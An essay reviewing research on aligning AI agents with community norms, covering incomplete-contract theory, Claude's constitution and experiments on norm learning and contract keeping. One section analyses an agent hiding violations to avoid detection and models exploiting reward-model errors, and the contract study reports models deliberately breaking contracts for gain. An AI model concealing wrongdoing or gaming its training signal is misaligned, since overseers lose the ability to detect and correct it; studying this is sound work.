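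Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the argument to language models, treating the model as the agent and its developer or user as the principal. The contract is a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action and r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x. The principal sees the response but not the internal process that produced it. The contract is incomplete because people can judge only a tiny share of possible responses, and because a term such as "no harmful bias" means different things in different contexts.

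Stańczak and colleagues give examples that resemble the vase case. A model that suggests an evening in a bar may give bad advice in a region that prohibits alcohol, and a model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic may describe remote work as unprofessional. To fill such gaps, they propose research on social norms, on economic methods of combining different people's preferences, and on written rules and principles. Their formal analogy is strained where they describe the model as implicitly accepting or rejecting the contract, because by rejection they mean that training fails to produce the desired output, and failing to learn is different from refusing.

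These two papers build on the argument, although Hadfield co-wrote the second, so it is not independent support. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) merely cite it once in *Full-Stack Alignment*, in a passage on AI negotiators, to support the point that cooperation depends on shared values and norms. Hadfield gave them feedback on a draft, and they too want agents that can recognise and adapt to norms. But they mainly propose explicit, structured models of what people value and why, which they call thick models of value.

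### Unjust norms

Communities disagree, and they sometimes agree on something unjust. Edelman and colleagues describe an AI moderator that rigidly enforces a rule against slurs and bans members of minorities who have reclaimed those words as part of their identity. Slavery is a more serious case, because an AI that had accurately learned the norms of a slaveholding society would have helped to enforce them.

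Disagreement is the easier problem, because courts and legislatures exist partly to settle it. Hadfield says an AI should be aligned with a community's institutions rather than with a fixed set of norms, so that when the institutions change a rule, the AI changes with them. When asked whether AI agents should be able to change norms themselves, she said people should decide this through their institutions. Deferring to institutions does not resolve the case of slavery, because courts and legislatures upheld it too.

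A better reply needs a standard for criticising the community. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest using what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Their AI would follow established rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a rule fits badly. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but all the neighbours of a New Year's Eve party have agreed to it, the AI could recognise that the rule's purpose allows an exception.

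Levine and colleagues tried this on 240 cases that AI agents might meet. In half of them, everyone would benefit from breaking a rule. Language models that followed rules did poorly on that half, while models that simulated a bargain did almost perfectly on both halves. But the researchers used their own theory to decide which answers were correct, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory but doesn't test whether the theory is right.

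Simulated bargaining can also preserve an injustice. One way Levine and colleagues propose to judge an agreement is to multiply together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose two people divide 100, and without an agreement the first would have nothing and the second 40. If the first gets x, the product is x(60 − x), which is highest at x = 30. The second person then gets 70, because they would have more without an agreement. The method is therefore good at finding exceptions that benefit everybody, but much less reliable when people's starting positions are unjust.

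### Avoiding detection

An agent that wants to avoid sanctions can behave well or avoid getting caught. If the worker breaks the vase while she is alone, she may hide the pieces. With a penalty L and a probability d that someone finds out, her expected penalty is dL, and hiding the pieces lowers d.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield invite this objection when they say that the worker avoids the vase if she concludes that the community *will* penalize breaking it. The best reply is that the loss they propose for an AI depends on what people *would* judge wrongful. People would condemn a hidden breakage if they knew of it, so hiding it does not reduce the loss. Hiding it should increase the loss, since people would condemn the concealment too.

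Training an AI to use this standard is harder. Developers learn about people's judgements from behaviour that people have seen, so if hidden violations never attract criticism, a system trained on people's reactions may learn to treat those violations as acceptable. Developers would need to show the people judging the system everything it did, including what it tried to conceal. Even then, the system might find actions that its predictor wrongly classifies as acceptable, just as language models exploit the errors of reward models.

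### Gaps as an opportunity for the public

Stańczak and colleagues end their paper with an alternative view, in which underspecified goals are not mainly a defect. According to this view, people's values develop through conversation and conflict, and teachers, doctors and others could use the gaps in a model's goals to shape the systems they work with. The objection to the contract metaphor is that it reduces a political question to an agreement between stakeholders and makes incompleteness look like the designer's problem. On this view, developers should build interfaces through which groups of users can revise a model's aims together.

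Much of this is compatible with the original argument. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose for a third party to fill later, and the implied terms they describe come from the community rather than the designer. Proponents of the alternative view are right to ask who counts as the community. A worker and her employer usually live in the same society and can both use its courts, but a language model's users may have no say in how its developer fills the gaps.

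Even with public participation, an AI still needs to be able to predict norms. A public discussion takes weeks or months, but the robot has to act when the vase appears. The public can set and revise the standards, but the AI must apply them to cases nobody has discussed.

### Written constitutions and institutions for AI

Some developers write down the principles they want a model to follow. In a method called constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against these written principles, then trains on the results. Hadfield thinks a document is not enough. A national constitution uses general phrases such as "due process" so that it can survive great changes, and it works only because institutions settle what the phrases mean. Courts, for example, have rules about which evidence they may hear, who may argue before them and what happens when nine judges disagree.

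Edelman and colleagues show how much a short principle leaves open. An AI is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. The principle does not determine which response is right, and the AI may choose differently next time.

Both criticisms came before Anthropic replaced the constitution for its Claude models, a change announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The old document was a list of standalone principles, while the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways, so that the model can judge unforeseen cases. The new constitution also keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

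Giving a model reasons deals with part of the problem. A model that knows why helpfulness matters has grounds to explain the concepts to the student. Reasons might also have prevented the failure in one of Hadfield's examples, in which a model told not to draw only white men produces inappropriate pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human designer, she says, would know better or would ask what the client wanted. But more explanation may not settle which of two reasonable readings of the document is right. The constitution partly allows for this. Because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, it tells Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. People can then correct a bad interpretation. Hadfield also wants a recognised procedure, independent of the model, for deciding which interpretation is bad.

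In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left "for another day" the question of whether robots would need specialised legal institutions, and they have since taken it up together. Hadfield argues that AI agents may be unable to read human institutions, or may act too fast and in too great a number for those institutions to handle. She describes possible digital institutions, including shared collections of judged cases and services that an agent could query before it acts. The robot with the sacred vase could then ask, as the worker would. To keep the answers tied to human judgement, she suggests adapting the jury, in which ordinary people decide whether behaviour was acceptable.

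An institution of this kind has authority only if everyone knows that everyone else looks to it when deciding what to punish. A developer cannot create that authority by publishing a database. The need for such an institution will grow if AI agents start to run businesses, since they will have to decide, for example, whether to deal with a company that discriminates in hiring. Hadfield expects that such agents may eventually become legal persons, as corporations did, which would let a supplier sue the agent itself for breaking a contract.

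A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions which no longer depend on people to carry out their decisions could drift away from what people want. Hadfield replied that an AI can follow human institutions without voting, judging or sitting on juries. But she conceded that corporations, which are artificial legal persons too, have gained the power to influence the institutions that are supposed to control them.

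## Experiments on whether AI agents can learn a community's norms

Language models are trained on text full of human norms, so a robot controlled by one may walk around the vase without being told to. The problem Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield posed in 2018 may therefore no longer exist for such robots.

This is a good objection for norms that people write about, but many norms belong to a single place. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a new employee at a care home who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, so the employee learns them by watching the others and noticing whom they correct. A care robot would have to do the same. Researchers call this normative competence, the ability to work out from a community's behaviour and sanctions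 which norms it enforces, and to act on them.

Familiar norms are of little use for testing whether an AI agent can learn a community's norms. If a model queues in a simulated café, it may have worked out the rule from the other customers or recalled what people usually do in cafés. Experimenters therefore invent norms, such as a queue that runs two steps to the right before it leads away from the counter. A model that reliably follows this norm must have learned it from the agents around it.

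A new worker at a real care home can guess most of the rules, but a model tested on invented norms cannot rely on such guesses. A model that scores badly on these tests might therefore do much better in a real workplace, except where the local rule differs from what most people would expect.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were interested in arbitrary norms before anyone used them to test language models. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a norm a silly rule if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, even if the norm matters a great deal to the people who follow it. A dress code is a silly rule in this sense, while a speed limit is an important rule.

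Their example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The other villagers mocked the one man who made longer arrows with bright feathers. An AI that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly well would break the community's rules.

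Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why groups keep silly rules. In the model, belonging to a group is worthwhile only if enough members will punish violations of the important rules, and nobody knows exactly how many will. Each interaction shows whether one more member is a punisher. Silly rules add interactions in which nothing is at stake, so members learn faster. If three quarters of all interactions fall under silly rules, a member sees four times as many signals as important rules alone would provide.

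Punishers lose a little in every interaction, so the extra information is worth having only when that loss is very small. When it was, simulated groups of 100 with many silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm about the number of punishers, and they broke up faster when punishers really had become too few. But when the loss rose to 0.02, compared with the 1 that could be gained or lost in each important interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

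Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, then tested silly rules on agents that learn by trial and error. The agents foraged in a world with a poisonous berry whose harmful effects were delayed. They learned to avoid it better when other agents punished eating it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised their overall returns further by helping them learn to enforce and obey norms in general. These agents learned during training, but a care robot would have to learn after deployment.

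### A debate with a hidden norm

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn a community's norms. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents that run on GPT-5 Nano. The newcomer answers better when it sees the established agents' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

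The 48 norms include using a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more.

The newcomer did not learn the norm from a record of the last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent, and even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, rarely followed the norm when given only this record. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they did not mention norms, and they told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others avoided it. A person with those instructions might well rephrase the argument instead of adding a check mark.

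The researchers then added a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the message resemble those in past transcripts.
- Infer + Edit writes down a guess at the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met a refusal.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be.

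The modules helped, but how much depended on the model inside them and on the norm. On average, messages followed the norm 69 percent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36 percent with Qwen3 8B and 35 percent with GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. With Direct Edit and Qwen3 8B, messages followed a rule to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but less than 2 percent when the word was "zorbax". The two rules have the same structure, so a general ability to infer norms cannot explain the difference.

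Norms that required an exact count, such as using "true" exactly twice, were especially hard, with an average score of 17 percent. A model can learn such a rule and still miscount, so these scores depend on both learning the norm and carrying it out.

In a further experiment, individual established agents also had habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were a star symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. It could in principle have told the norm from the habits, because an agent without one of the habits still received full replies. In general, the modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits, although the two that looked for signs of enforcement, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat less.

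Children copy pointless actions too, often because they take them for norms, but they copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To see whether language models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the agents kept copying even though it made them worse at following the norm and answering the question. This is plausible, because the drop was largest for the modules that had copied most before. But the sonnets may also have made a small symbol in the transcript harder to notice.

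### Fifty norms in a grid world

Li and colleagues tested stronger models in a setting that makes sanctions much easier to see. A newcomer moves around a simulated café with other agents, each pursuing its own goals. The café has a hidden norm, and when an agent breaks it, a red cross appears beside that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at least one of the other agents breaks it in that time.

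The researchers then save the model's final description of the norm and test it in new episodes, some in the same café and some in other places, such as a library or a bank. Each episode has two goals, for example taking a seat and then leaving. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm cannot succeed by luck. An episode counts as a joint success only if the agent reaches both goals without violating the norm.

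Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of the goals in the café but achieved joint success in 55.3 percent of episodes. The joint success rate was 44.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 0 and 3.3 percent for the four smaller models. The table gives the percentage of joint success in the café for each of the four families of norms.

| Family and example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | Best human result |
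|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure: move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100 |
| Coordination: queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88 |
| Allocation: use the door for your shirt colour | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67 |
| All 50 norms (25 for humans) | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88 |

The fourth column helps distinguish failing to learn a norm from failing to follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 points below perfect, but it gained about 47 of those points when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 percent in unfamiliar places, almost as high as in familiar ones, which suggests that it had usually learned a norm and not just a route through the café.

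The human result of 88 percent is based on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four people per norm. The researchers used the best performance because they wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, so the figure does not show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

### Learning from other agents' mistakes

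The models in NormGym learned mainly from their own violations, whereas the new employee at the care home learns largely from what happens to other people. The models' descriptions of the norm improved most after they were penalized themselves, less after another agent was penalized, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to stay away from agents of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but abandoned the belief only after it was penalized itself.

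The design of the experiment may explain some of this. The models' written memory recorded their own violations but not other agents' penalties, which appeared only in the picture for that step. A model that didn't write down what it saw could easily lose that evidence. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw happen to others, or relying equally on that and on their own violations.

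Training did little to change this pattern. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version practised both choosing permissible actions and judging whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Its joint success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, or seven of 51 episodes. A version that practised only the judgements improved its accuracy on them from 53 to 80 percent but still scored 0 in the full test. After training, the models still learned almost nothing from what happened to others. A larger model might benefit more from the training.

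The researchers also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents, one for each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties, one type completed every task in the café but achieved joint success in 6.7 percent of episodes. Penalties for violations and collisions raised joint success to 8.0 percent, but the share of goals completed fell to 10.7 percent and the agents spent more than half their steps waiting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal to assign a loss to wrongful actions carries the same risk, because an AI that cannot predict which actions are wrongful may do nothing to avoid the loss.

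### Why the two studies disagree about copying

Copying looked like a smaller problem in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm, whereas the agents in the debate often treated such habits as part of the norm.

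GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that Wynn and colleagues used in this experiment, which probably explains part of the difference. The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had already solved all eight.

Sanctions were also clearer in the grid world. A red cross identifies one agent and one move, whereas a refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, and any of its features could be the cause. The NormGym prompt also explained what the crosses meant and asked the model to infer the norm. In the debate, the Direct Edit module was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, which partly explains why it copied habits. That explanation does not apply to the Contrastive module, whose instructions defined a norm as something an agent is excluded for not following.

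The two studies also measured different things: Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, but an agent in NormGym could copy the pauses and still earn a perfect score. The models' descriptions of the norms were less accurate than one would expect from those six perfect scores. In one of its two failures, GPT-5.6 Sol took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way and missed the real rule, which forbade one of the doors. In the main experiment, 43 percent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final descriptions were not part of the true norm. Strong models therefore seem to invent extra rules too, though these often do no harm in a grid world. Running the same model in both settings would show how much the clarity of the sanctions matters.

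Neither experiment closely resembles a real community. The established agents in NormGym follow scripts, and the norm never changes in either study. Hadfield wants AI agents to have normative competence mainly because norms change, but these experiments do not test whether a model would notice a change. She and Seokhyun Baek also co-wrote both papers, so the studies are not fully independent. Developers have since released models stronger than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and these newer models may do better.

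### Keeping a contract without a court

Normative competence also includes acting on a norm once the agent knows it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield on incomplete contracts, tested something close to this with written contracts. In the simulation, a customer and a caterer agree on prices, deliveries and payments, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks. Ingredient prices may change, food may spoil and deliveries may fall short.

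Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with each other 162 times and reached agreement in 159. About 15 percent of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. The models rarely added clauses for contingencies, such as one lowering the payment after a short delivery, unless the researchers prompted them to.

To test performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts of their own and ran 4,860 games with them. In some games, the other party was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. Against this program, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically withheld the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything, and earned about 6 percent more than a customer program that kept the contract.

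The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95 percent as when it was 55 percent, so difficulty does not explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94 percent of the customers' breaches and 56 percent of the suppliers' as deliberate.

However, the researchers had told the models to maximise their own gains, and nobody could punish a customer who withheld the last payment. A purely self-interested person would also withhold it under those conditions. The result supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that contracts depend on something outside the text. But both parties could read the terms being tested, so we can infer little from it about whether a model would respect an implied term, like the one that protects the vase.

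The rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when the prompt included an instruction not to break the contract first, or information that the parties would deal with each other again. The prospect of future dealings resembles one of the worker's reasons for walking round the vase, since she also wants to keep her job. But with both additions to the prompt, suppliers earned much less than a program that kept its contracts. A company that deploys such an agent may therefore have a financial reason to leave the instructions out, and Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need real institutions to reward it.
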